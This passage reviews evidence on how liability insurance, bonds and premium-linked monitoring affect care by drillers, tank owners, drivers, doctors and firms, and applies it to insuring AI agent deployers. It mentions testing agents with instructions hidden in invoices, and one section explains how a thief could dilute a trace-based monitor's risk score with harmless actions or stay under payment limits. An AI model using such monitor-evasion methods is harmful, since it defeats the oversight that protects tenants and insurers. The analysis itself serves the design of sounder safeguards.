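Compulsory cover seems to have had the opposite effect on small oil and gas producers. These producers can pollute groundwater or cause explosions, and many have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe. In 2012 almost 5,000 firms reported production in Texas, and the vast majority had less than $2 million in annual revenue.

In 2001 Texas required all oil and gas producers to have a bond, extending a rule that had covered some of them since 1991. A producer could deposit assets with the regulator or buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves environmental damage behind. Insurers based the price on the producer's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

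*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares firms that came under the bond requirement at different points in the year. Each producer had to obtain its bond when it next renewed its yearly operating licence, and the renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied for one. The timing was therefore unrelated to how safe the firms were. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between states, which may differ in many ways.

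An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the rule immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of business, almost 70% more than would normally have left. Most of these were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs.

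Blowouts and violations of water protection rules also fell substantially. Violations fell among small producers, with no meaningful change among large ones. The theory predicts this, since a large producer could already expect to pay for its own damage. Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from production moving to larger firms with better records.

The bonds did not solve the problem, partly because they are too small. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reported that the bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells in Texas had reached a record $202 million by May 2026.

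Producers can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman show in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American wells are often sold, and tend to go to firms with less revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts but are less likely to plug the wells. A deployer could do something similar by moving a risky AI agent into a small company with few assets, unless the law required enough cover to make this pointless.

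### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The fuel-tank study compares two ways of pricing the same insurance. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring petrol stations and other owners of underground tanks to show they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. The funds charged every owner the same price, whether the tanks were new fibreglass or old bare steel that was likely to corrode.

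By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund, so tank owners there had to turn to private insurers, whose premiums depended on the risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) follows individual sites over 14 years and compares Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds.

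The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to those states. This avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. The savings came from owners who replaced or closed leak-prone tanks before they leaked, because private insurers gave them a financial incentive to do so.

Yin and colleagues consider several other explanations for the results. The results don't simply reflect careful owners choosing private insurers, because owners had no reason to do so while a subsidised fund was available. Michigan also expected more leaks than other states when it closed its fund. Owners might have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, but the penalty for failing to report one was $11,000 a day. Tanks everywhere were improving ahead of a 1998 federal deadline, which is why the comparison with neighbouring states matters. Still, the study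 rests mainly on one state's decision, and Michigan may have differed from its neighbours in other ways during those years.

The study shows that flat-price insurance leads to more leaks than insurance priced by risk. It can't show whether insured tank owners are more careful than uninsured ones, because nearly every owner had insurance both before and after the change.

### Why drivers and small firms responded differently

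Limited assets can't explain the difference between drivers and small drillers, because uninsured drivers are often judgment-proof too. Cohen and Dehejia note that people who own little often have good reason not to buy insurance. Under the theory, compulsory cover should make them more careful, as it did small drillers, provided that insurers could see how they behaved.

Suppose a driver has $20,000 in savings and a policy that pays up to $25,000, the lowest minimum that any state requires according to Jin. Without insurance, a $20,000 accident would use up the driver's savings. With it, the driver loses only a deductible or a higher premium. An accident causing $500,000 of harm would wipe out the savings with or without the policy. The policy therefore removes much of the reason to avoid ordinary accidents and adds no reason to avoid terrible ones.

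A driller's bond pays the state only if the driller goes out of business, so a solvent driller still pays all its own bills. That leaves much less room for moral hazard. Even if insurers could not see how careful a driller was, Boomhower expects the bond would not change how carefully it worked and would only raise the cost of being in a dangerous business. The most careless firms might still leave the industry.

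The price of insurance also followed risk more closely for firms than for drivers. An insurer can learn a good deal from a single inspection of a steel tank, because the tank's material doesn't change until someone replaces it. Before insurers could monitor driving, they knew a driver's record but not whether the driver had recently been speeding.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, add that insurance can work for small firms where fines do not, because a firm that can declare bankruptcy has little to fear from a fine after a leak but has to pay its premium before any leak happens.

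Insurers can also keep dangerous policyholders out only if every insurer refuses to cover them. Texas producers who could not get an affordable bond had to close. But Sloan, Robinson and Eldred find that American motor insurers sort drivers by risk, which ensures that unsafe drivers can still buy private insurance.

Larkfield resembles a tank owner in some ways and a driver in others. An insurer could check once whether Larkfield's software caps the agent's daily payments, but could not easily see whether staff read each request before approving it. Larkfield is small enough that a large theft would ruin it, as a serious spill would ruin a small driller. But a standard liability policy, like a motor policy, would pay Larkfield's bills while it was still solvent. Larkfield also has no operating licence for its AI agent that an official could refuse to renew. A compulsory bond that paid victims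 only after the deployer had failed would be closer to the Texas rule, though it would not protect the deployer.

### Carelessness and intent

Law changes are useful for studying carelessness because they alter the cost of accidents for thousands of people at once, and because accidents are common enough to count. Deliberate harm is much harder to study this way. Few drivers run people over on purpose, so a law could double the number and barely change total road deaths. And where the usual exclusion for intentional harm holds, compulsory insurance does not change what such a driver has to pay, so there is no effect to measure.

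Jin's result does not carry over to deliberate harm either. Drivers who glance at their phones may ignore the cost of an accident because it isn't on their minds, but an owner who plans to have an AI agent send tenants false bills has presumably thought about the money and the chance of getting caught.

Abandoning an unplugged well is the closest thing in this evidence to deliberate wrongdoing. A driller who does it knows that the well may pollute the groundwater and that somebody else will have to pay to plug it. After the 2001 rule, far fewer Texas firms left wells unplugged when production ended. This suggests that compulsory cover can discourage some wrongs that people commit knowingly to save money.

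But Texas knew who its producers were, and an unplugged well stays in place, so the state could find it, trace it to its last operator and claim on the bond. False cleaning charges sent to 600 former tenants are easier to miss, since many of the tenants may pay them.

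## Field data: premiums tied to monitored behaviour, for drivers and AI agents

When most American states made car insurance compulsory, insurers knew little about how their customers drove. Many now offer a discount to customers who drive with a sensor in the car, and several companies want to monitor AI agents in a similar way. The evidence on drivers comes from the records of hundreds of thousands of customers, while the evidence on AI agents comes from simulations and from companies that sell the monitoring.

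### Drivers who accepted a sensor

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied the first large monitoring programme in American motor insurance, using one insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a small device into the car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and beeped when a driver did something that would count against them. Drivers got about 5% off their first premium for agreeing to be monitored. At renewal the insurer made a lasting adjustment to their premium based on the results. The average adjustment was a 7% discount, but a bad score could bring a surcharge.

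Monitored drivers might have fewer accidents because careful people are more willing to accept a monitoring device, or because the device makes people more careful. To separate these explanations, Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's liability claims during the six months of monitoring with the same driver's claims in the following year, after the device was removed. They then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who were never monitored.

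Claims were 23% lower during the monitored half-year than afterwards. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a fully monitored half-year would have brought about 30% fewer claims. The drivers made 0.009 fewer claims each. The gap between them and comparable unmonitored drivers was 0.014 claims, so changed behaviour explains 64% of it. The rest is selection, because safer drivers were more likely to sign up.

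The improvement lasted only for the six months of monitoring. Drivers who had finished the programme still made about 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in the next six months, but that was because they drove more safely even without monitoring. Their scores also continued to predict accidents, which gave the insurer some lasting information about whom to charge less. The best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more.

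An insurer that monitored a lettings company's refund approvals for six months might get the same result, with clerks checking carefully until the monitoring stopped. A cap on payments would probably last longer, because it would stay in place until someone removed it.

The 30% estimate applies to volunteers, who may find it easier than other people to drive better. More than a quarter of those who started the programme dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. If some left because they could not improve, the estimate is too high for drivers in general. Unreported accidents are less of a problem here than in the Israeli study of company cars, because Jin and Vasserman counted only liability claims, where another driver usually wants to be paid.

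Jin and Vasserman also modelled what would happen if the insurer had to share its scores with competitors, who could then bid for the careful drivers. The average driver wanted $93 to accept being monitored, and the insurer offered upfront discounts to compensate, hoping to recover the money later. In the model, an insurer that had to share its scores would offer smaller discounts, fewer drivers would accept the device, and customers would end up worse off.

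### Being watched, being warned and being paid

Drivers with a device know someone is watching, hear a beep when they make a mistake and expect money for driving well, so Jin and Vasserman cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched.

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses daily sensor readings from customers of a large American insurer who, between 2012 and 2014, accepted a device that monitored their driving for six months. The number of hard brakes per day fell by 21% over the six months, while mileage did not change significantly. Drivers received an immediate warning after each hard brake and a weekly email about their performance, and they earned a permanent discount that averaged 12%. The insurer never raised anyone's premium because of the readings.

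All drivers got the same warnings, but a percentage discount is worth more where premiums are high. Premiums were typically higher in no-fault states, and drivers there improved more. This suggests that the money had some effect of its own, although no-fault states may also differ from the others in ways that affect driving.

The 21% fall in hard braking is weaker evidence than Jin and Vasserman's figure. Soleymanian and colleagues had no data on drivers before they installed the device, or on drivers without one, so some of the fall may be people getting used to a new car or a new commute. Fewer hard brakes also may not mean fewer crashes.

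In Jin's study of phone use, drivers ignored a change in their insurance, which seems to contradict these results. But those drivers heard about the change in an email, whereas the plug-in device reminded its drivers when they braked. If that explains the difference, a lettings company's insurer would do best to tie the discount to something the company's clerks see as they work, such as a warning that a refund is going to an account the tenant has never used.

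### Quebec, where nobody could opt out

Quebec has a single public insurer for road injuries, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec. It charged every driver the same premium until 1 December 1992, when it began setting premiums by the demerit points each driver had collected for traffic offences over the previous two years. Drivers paid these premiums every two years. This is experience rating based on violations, which are much more common than accidents.

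Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, followed about 40,000 licence holders from 1983 to 1996. After a reform introduced new premiums, recorded violations fell 12.5%, from 17.6 to 15.4 a year per 100 drivers. They estimated that the premiums reduced violations by 15%.

Self-selection cannot explain this result, because the scheme covered everyone. But universal coverage left no unaffected group to compare with, so anything else that changed in Quebec around 1992 might have contributed. The figures count only violations that led to a conviction. Police officers may have let more drivers off with a warning once a conviction cost more, which would exaggerate the improvement. More radar traps during the same years would have hidden some of the improvement.

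Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l’assurance automobile*, found that Quebec's insurance pricing reform reduced both accidents and violations, and that a driver's demerit points over two years predicted their accidents in the next two. Quebec has kept the scheme. According to Carscoops, drivers with demerit points pay significantly higher licence fees in 2026.

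Traffic violations are a good basis for premiums because the police record them. Nobody does the same for AI agents. If an insurer based Larkfield's premium on the incidents Larkfield reported, Larkfield would probably report fewer.

Pinquet and colleagues also doubt that premiums alone deter reckless drivers. Quebec suspends the licence of anyone who reaches 15 points, which takes about six offences in two years. Suspension removes dangerous drivers from the road whether or not they care about the cost. Ordinary drivers became more careful as their points built up, apparently because they feared losing their licences. For a deployer's insurer, the nearest equivalent to suspending a licence is cutting off an agent's access to the bank account.

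### What an insurer could see of an AI agent

Cyber insurers often rely on questionnaires, which a customer can fill in carelessly or dishonestly. An insurer that wanted to check directly would start with a list of every agent the company runs and what each one may do. Larkfield's agent can read tenancy records, email tenants and make payments. If the largest deposit it ever returns is $3,000, it doesn't need permission to send $50,000, and the insurer can ask Larkfield to remove that permission before quoting a price.

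The insurer could then test a copy of the agent. Its testers might hide instructions in a contractor's invoice or pose as a tenant's flatmate, and count how often the agent paid them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026) argue that insurers need such tests because claims records will always be out of date. They estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They recommend using test scores in place of the missing claims data and charging less when specific safeguards are in place.

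After the policy starts, the insurer can monitor the agent through its log, much as it monitors a driver through a car sensor. The log can record every email the agent read, every payment it made and the time at which a clerk approved each payment. If one clerk approves 80 refunds in two minutes, the insurer can tell that the clerk isn't reading them.

An insurer can also use software between an AI agent and the bank to check each payment against a set of rules and hold back any that break them. It cannot intervene this way in a car, where the sensor only beeps after the driver has braked.

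All of this needs repeating whenever the agent changes, because it may behave differently the day after its vendor switches to a new model.

### Who is offering this

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer where Trout works, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and outside auditors check companies against it. For a business the size of Larkfield, the relevant certificate would be its vendor's, because the vendor builds most of the safeguards. The insurer has a reason to keep the standard strict, because it pays when insured agents fail, but also a reason to make it lenient, because strict standards put customers off. No one yet knows whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

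Trout and colleagues propose that insurers consider such audits when pricing a policy, and perhaps refuse to cover companies without one. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. Trout has 36 co-authors, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and large insurers, though not all co-authors endorse every claim. Their paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is a plan for an industry that barely exists, and no trial has tested its recommendations on monitoring.

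A survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, shows how little insurers currently know about their customers' handling of AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters questioned thought their customers managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people, so they may not be directly comparable.

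Trout and colleagues also want insurers to work with the companies that supply the models, who could show them how much a policyholder uses AI and whether its controls are working. This could reveal an agent that Larkfield had left off its list, but not one that ran a downloaded model on the owner's own computer.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, says it already combines monitoring of AI agents with insurance (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). The company says it finds all of a customer's agents and scores the risk of each, repeating the scoring whenever an agent's model, tools or data change. It also says it checks every decision against the customer's rules, blocks those that break them and insures the remaining risk. Harbor says its customers include banks and insurers in the United States, Europe and Latin America.

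These are a seller's launch-day claims, and they include no figures on losses prevented. Harbor also argues that because an insurer pays for losses, it has every reason to measure rigorously and make its controls work. That is the general argument for premium-based monitoring, but an insurer can also protect itself by narrowing the policy or disputing claims. Harbor is more convincing on why agents need live controls. It notes that an employee's mistake usually happens once, while an agent may repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Larkfield's 200 false eviction notices are an example of such a repeated mistake.

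### From a log to a premium

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method for pricing an agent's behaviour, called "trace-economic underwriting". A trace is the log of everything an agent did in one task. The method prices each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same action may be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank.

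Software first sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then rates the action on five measures:

- how hard it is to undo;
- how much it affects;
- how uncertain the agent was;
- when in the task it happened;
- how clearly a log would show that the agent caused the harm.

The software multiplies a weighted sum of the last four by the first, irreversibility. Reading files therefore scores zero, however many the agent reads, because there is nothing to undo. A completed payment gets 0.9 for irreversibility and a permanent deletion gets 1.

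Xu and colleagues work through a task in which an agent repairs a program that misreads dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081 and the database update, which the agent ran without a rehearsal, scores 0.621. The task's score combines the average action with the worst one:

0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

A standard S-shaped curve turns this score into a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which adds a 5% margin, $50 for administration and 30% of the roughly $18,300 average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

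Hardly anyone would pay that to insure a single task with $29,200 at stake, and rehearsing the update on a copy of the database would surely cost less. Such a price may be most useful as a reason to rehearse first. In the example, the system would also stop the agent before the update, because the estimated chance of a loss had passed 15% and the action was hard to undo.

However, the result depends heavily on how many of the worst actions are counted. The method's general formula averages the worst fifth, or two actions out of ten, but the example uses only the single worst. Averaging the worst two would cut the estimated chance of a loss to about 13%, and the system would have let the update through.

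### Testing the method without any claims

Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to test the method on because, they say, closed claims histories for AI agents do not exist yet. They used 25,000 invented tasks and 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, and assigned an estimated cost to each kind of failure in the real logs.

On the invented tasks, a single price for every user of a product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price differed by $569. Much of this improvement was built into the simulation, which drew a chance of failure for each task and then generated the log from that number. Real logs are less informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, the method gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

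The tests of live blocking used the 1,000 real logs with the estimated losses:

| Rule for stopping the agent | Share of tasks stopped for review | Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop it, only charge a premium | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Stop at any deletion, database action or payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Stop when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |
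| Stop when a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

Charging accurate premiums did not reduce losses at all in Xu and colleagues' simulation. They conclude that a premium only transfers a loss, whereas stopping the agent prevents it. But their simulated customers can respond to a high premium only by declining the insurance, and cannot rehearse a database update or cap payments, so the experiment could not have found a deterrent effect. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study did respond to a price, or at least to being scored for one.

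Experts who checked 300 of the labelled logs accepted 295 labels unchanged. They fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest, so the check supports the method's judgements of risk more than its dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues accept that their results can be used to rank different policies but not to set real premiums.

They also limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, since an insurer needs many similar logs to learn from. The method would cover Larkfield's agent but not an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

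### People who try to beat the monitor

The simplest way for a driver to fool a braking sensor is to brake gently, which is what the insurer wants. Someone misusing an AI agent to steal is instead trying to commit the same theft in a way the monitor will not flag. None of the driving studies includes a comparable case.

Scoring a log by averaging its worst fifth of actions would make misuse easy to disguise. A thief who had the agent make the same database update but also read 90 harmless files would cut the estimated chance of a loss from 13% to about 5%, close to the 4.7% for a log with no risky actions. If the score used the single worst action instead, the extra files would lower the estimate only from 22% to 18%. Xu and colleagues checked how random errors in the labels changed their results, but not how deliberate deception would.

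More fundamentally, the five measures describe how much damage an action could do, not why someone wanted it. A refund to a thief posing as a flatmate looks almost the same in the log as a refund to the flatmate. The bookkeeper who steals deposits probably knows the limit above which the system holds a payment, and can stay under it.

Staying under a limit slows the thief down. An outsider who takes over the agent and emails new bank details to 600 tenants in an hour will stand out in any log. Sending ten a day might avoid notice, but it gives the tenants weeks in which to ring the office. The insurer may also do better to reward safeguards that don't depend on spotting the thief. If Larkfield phones tenants before it changes their bank details, the check works however ordinary the thief's activity looks in the log. Monitoring lets the insurer confirm that the calls are happening and reward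 them with a lower premium. That discount influences Larkfield rather than the thief, and Larkfield has no reason to mislead anybody about its precautions except perhaps to save money on them.

Larkfield's owner is harder to monitor. Harbor enforces the customer's own rules, so an owner who plans to invent cleaning charges can write rules that allow them. The owner could also run the fraud through an agent the insurer doesn't know about, or refuse monitoring altogether. In a voluntary scheme, careful deployers would tend to sign up, as safer drivers did, so a vendor's figures showing fewer losses among monitored customers would prove little without a comparison like Jin and Vasserman's.

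Live monitoring would do more to deter an owner who learns of the false eviction notices from letting them continue. The log would show when the owner opened the warning, and the insurer would have seen the warning too. An owner who expects this has less reason to avoid reading the agent's reports and more reason to stop the agent on the first day. However, some owners might avoid monitoring, because a log that earns Larkfield a discount could later give the insurer grounds for refusing to pay. The American motor insurer did not use its sensor data when it handled claims, but Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a forensic report before they settle a major AI claim.

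### Whether premiums have changed any deployer's behaviour

No published field study appears to show whether premiums or monitoring by insurers make companies more careful with their AI agents.

Counting thefts would be a slow way to find out whether monitoring AI deployers reduces theft. If 2% of deployers suffer a theft each year and monitoring cuts this by 30%, as it cut drivers' claims, a study would need roughly 7,000 monitored companies and as many unmonitored ones to detect the difference reliably within a year. Precautions are much easier to count. An insurer could offer a discount for checking changes of bank details, start it at different times for different customers, and see from their logs whether the checks became more common and whether they continued after the discount ended.

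## Claims records and interviews: insurers of doctors, lawyers, directors and police

AI insurers have hardly any claims to learn from, while insurers of professionals have decades of claims records. The best records are for American doctors, because a national database has every malpractice payment made over an individual doctor's work since 1992. For insurers of company directors, employers, lawyers and police forces, most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who sell, price and buy the policies. Malpractice is nearly always carelessness, so the medical evidence is relevant to the precautions that AI deployers take. Police insurance is closer to the case of deliberate misuse, because it often pays for officers' deliberate acts.

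### Why careless doctors pay the same as careful ones

In 1976 American doctors paid from $75 to more than $50,000 a year for malpractice insurance. Danzon (1980), in *Why Are Malpractice Premiums So High — or So Low?*, found that a doctor's state, specialty and amount of cover accounted for roughly 60% of the variation. Insurers still quote prices by specialty and county. In New Jersey in 1988, an allergist paid about $4,000 a year and a neurosurgeon $42,000, according to Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*. A doctor's own record had little effect on the premium. Insurers typically imposed surcharges on fewer than 1% of their doctors and at most doubled the premium. Most set the surcharge by judgement, as a suitable "slap on the wrist", without estimating how many claims the doctor was likely to have.

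Rolph calculated what premiums would be if they were based on claims records, using the files of an insurer that covered about 70% of New Jersey's doctors. A dermatologist who performed major surgery and whose insurer had paid two claims in five years would pay $24,000 a year instead of $13,000. An anaesthetist with no paid claims would pay $16,000 instead of $19,000. But premiums would more than double for only about one doctor in 200, and those doctors accounted for less than 2% of paid claims.

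Malpractice claims are also a slow and noisy measure of care. In Rolph's data, 71% of closed claims ended without payment, and courts base the size of an award on the patient's injury, even when the doctor's mistake was slight. An insurer that wants to count only paid claims may have to wait years for claims to close. Ellis, Gallup and McGuire (1990), in *Should Medical Professional Liability Insurance Be Experience Rated*, examined four years of paid claims in New York. They agreed that doctors in the same specialty differ in risk, but warned that experience rating would impose large penalties and charge different premiums to doctors whose true risk was identical.

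Premiums don't even follow insurers' total costs closely. Black, Traczynski and Udalova (2022), in *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?*, compared premiums from 1990 to 2017 with what insurers paid out and spent on lawyers. They estimated that a 10% rise in those costs eventually raised premiums by only about 4%. In states that capped damages, premiums were roughly 50% higher relative to costs, apparently because insurers kept much of the saving. So if all the doctors in a state became more careful, they would get back only part of what they saved their insurers, and a doctor who became more careful alone would get back almost nothing.

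### What a claims record reveals

Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, examined 66,426 malpractice payments made between 2005 and 2014 and found that about 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of them. This is less damning than it sounds, because most doctors had no paid claims in those ten years, and rare events look concentrated even when they occur at random.

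Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, checked how much of the pattern was due to chance by counting paid claims for 881,876 American doctors in 2009–2013 and again in 2014–2018.

| Paid claims in 2009–2013 | Doctors | Share with at least one paid claim in 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
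| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |

If claims had fallen at random among the doctors in each state, fewer than 1,000 doctors would have had two or more in the second period, but 4,129 did. Some of the difference comes from specialty, which the national database does not record. But in Illinois, where Hyman and colleagues could separate surgeons and obstetricians from other doctors, those with one past claim still had three to four times the risk of another within each group. Lawyers looking up doctors' past claims don't seem to explain the pattern, which was the same in states that publish those claims and states that don't.

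A doctor's claims record is therefore informative, but an insurer that relied on it would miss most of the doctors who went on to have a paid claim in the second period, since 83% of them had none in the first. Of the doctors with one claim in the first period, 88% had none in the second, so a steep surcharge after a single claim would mostly hit doctors who were not about to have another. Claims records seem best suited to identifying the few doctors with several claims, whom an insurer could retrain or refuse to cover.

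### Whether liability makes doctors take more care

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals that face more liability give better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. Of 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no link and seven found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

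Critics have objected to how the review combines these studies. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, pointed out that the review mixes changes in the law with other measures of liability, such as premiums and past claims, which may have hidden a real effect. They also noted that doctors tend not to know how exposed they are to liability. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, which argues for loosening California's limit on damages, complains that the review treats a statistically uncertain result as a finding of no effect, and adds that in all but one study, the estimates for legal reforms were consistent with worse care after liability fell.

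That last claim is hard to reconcile with *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), in which Courtemanche and Garuccio review more than 100 pieces of evidence and list several reforms that were followed by better outcomes, especially in childbirth. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, generally reduced the amount of treatment without harming patients. A hospital association paid for their review, and hospitals tend to favor such caps. But they concede that many of the findings of no effect could reflect limited data.

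Two studies deserve more weight than the rest because of their design. In one, described in NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used the records of nearly 12 million people in the American military health system from 2003 to 2013 to compare patients who could sue for malpractice with patients who could not. Serving soldiers treated at military hospitals could not sue, but their families treated at the same hospitals could, as could soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber also tracked what happened when a base hospital closed and its soldiers moved to hospitals they could sue.

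Both comparisons gave the same result. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% fewer diagnostic tests, with no sign that more of them died or had to return to hospital. Military doctors are more often on a salary than other doctors, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the figures may not apply to ordinary hospitals. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have led mostly to more tests, which protect the doctor in court whether or not they help the patient. An insured lettings company might similarly have its AI agent produce a confirmation form for every refund, which would help the company in court but stop few thieves.

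In the other study, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found the opposite. They compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that did not. They tracked 22 kinds of avoidable injury using hospital billing records. In a 2020 version of the paper, which Needleman summarises, such injuries rose by 16% after the caps while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. An earlier draft put the increase in injuries at 10% to 15%. Injuries increased gradually over the years after the caps, and deaths did not rise.

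Billing records miss many errors, and Zabinski and Black acknowledge that something else may have changed in those five states. The effect is also surprisingly large. *Big Data and Deterrence* (Engstrom, 2015) reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims gets nothing. Patients therefore recover money for fewer than 2% of negligent injuries, and when they do, the insurer pays, usually without raising the doctor's premium. A cap on those payments gives a surgeon little obvious reason to count swabs less carefully. Hospitals may be responding instead, since a hospital, unlike a single doctor, can hire or dismiss safety staff when its legal bills change.

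These studies suggest that liability has at most a modest effect on care when insurers charge careful and careless doctors the same, and that any effect shows up in less serious injuries. They don't show how insurance itself affects care, because they compared doctors who faced more liability with doctors who faced less, and nearly all of them were insured throughout.

### Directors and employers

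Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others in the business and found that the insurers hardly monitor management. Economists would expect them to monitor it closely, since one large fraud or accounting scandal can cost them the whole policy. Unlike property insurers, they do not require companies to take preventive measures. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that they also let companies choose their own lawyers and don't manage the claims.

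Insurers do assess how a company is run before they sell it a policy. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007), a companion study, reports that underwriters try to charge badly governed companies more. They judge a company more by its "culture" and "character" than by formal features such as the make-up of the board. Higher premiums should give companies some reason to behave well, but the managers who decide how a company behaves pay the premium with shareholders' money.

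The same split at least partly explains the lack of monitoring. Baker and Griffith argue that managers buy the cover because it protects them personally. Such managers have little reason to choose an insurer that sends inspectors. Something similar could happen with AI cover. If Larkfield's owner picks the policy and the tenants who might lose their deposits have no say, an insurer that asked to read the agent's logs would probably lose the sale to one that didn't.

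Employers' insurers offer more help, but much of it is aimed at defending lawsuits rather than preventing misconduct. *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), by the law professor Shauhin Talesh, studies the policies that pay when staff sue over discrimination or harassment. Talesh attended the industry's conferences, interviewed people there and read the manuals that insurers give to employers. The advice treated the law mainly as a risk to be managed and leaned towards procedures and paperwork that would help an employer win in court.

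Some of this must do good, since a manager who has sat through harassment training may hesitate before harassing someone. With the rest, insurers reduce liability instead of harm, which is the problem Trout warns of.

### Lawyers who insure each other

Large law firms share the most internal information with their insurers. Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff found in *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017) that nearly half of the biggest American firms belong to mutual insurers. Members contribute capital and partners' time, and they tell the mutual about their finances, strategy, clients and possible liabilities, even though some of the other members are direct competitors.

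Firms accept inspection because members pay for one another's mistakes, so each wants the others inspected. A mutual also has no outside shareholders who might prefer quick growth in premiums to careful selection. The arrangement suits firms with hundreds of lawyers and large sums at stake, but a two-person practice could not spare the partners' time. Baker and Swedloff describe how the mutuals work and why firms join. They do not measure whether members' lawyers make fewer mistakes, and firms willing to be inspected were probably already careful.

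### Police forces

Police insurance most closely matches a deployer's position. When a police officer beats a suspect, the victim's lawyers usually want the money to come from the city, much as a cheated tenant would want it from Larkfield when a bookkeeper has used the agent to steal. The city did not intend the beating, but it hired, trained and supervised the officer. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of research by its author, the law professor John Rappaport, explains that cities across the United States insure against such claims. The policies often cover punitive damages and intentional acts, including assault and discrimination.

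Cities nearly always pay damages on their officers' behalf, according to research by Joanna Schwartz described in a review in the online journal Jotwell. This would seem to remove any remaining deterrence. Police departments may not bear the cost either, because the city often includes money for lawsuits in their annual budget. An officer whose city pays is in a similar position to an AI agent, which has no money to lose. In both cases, damages can change behaviour only through the organisation that controls the officer or agent.

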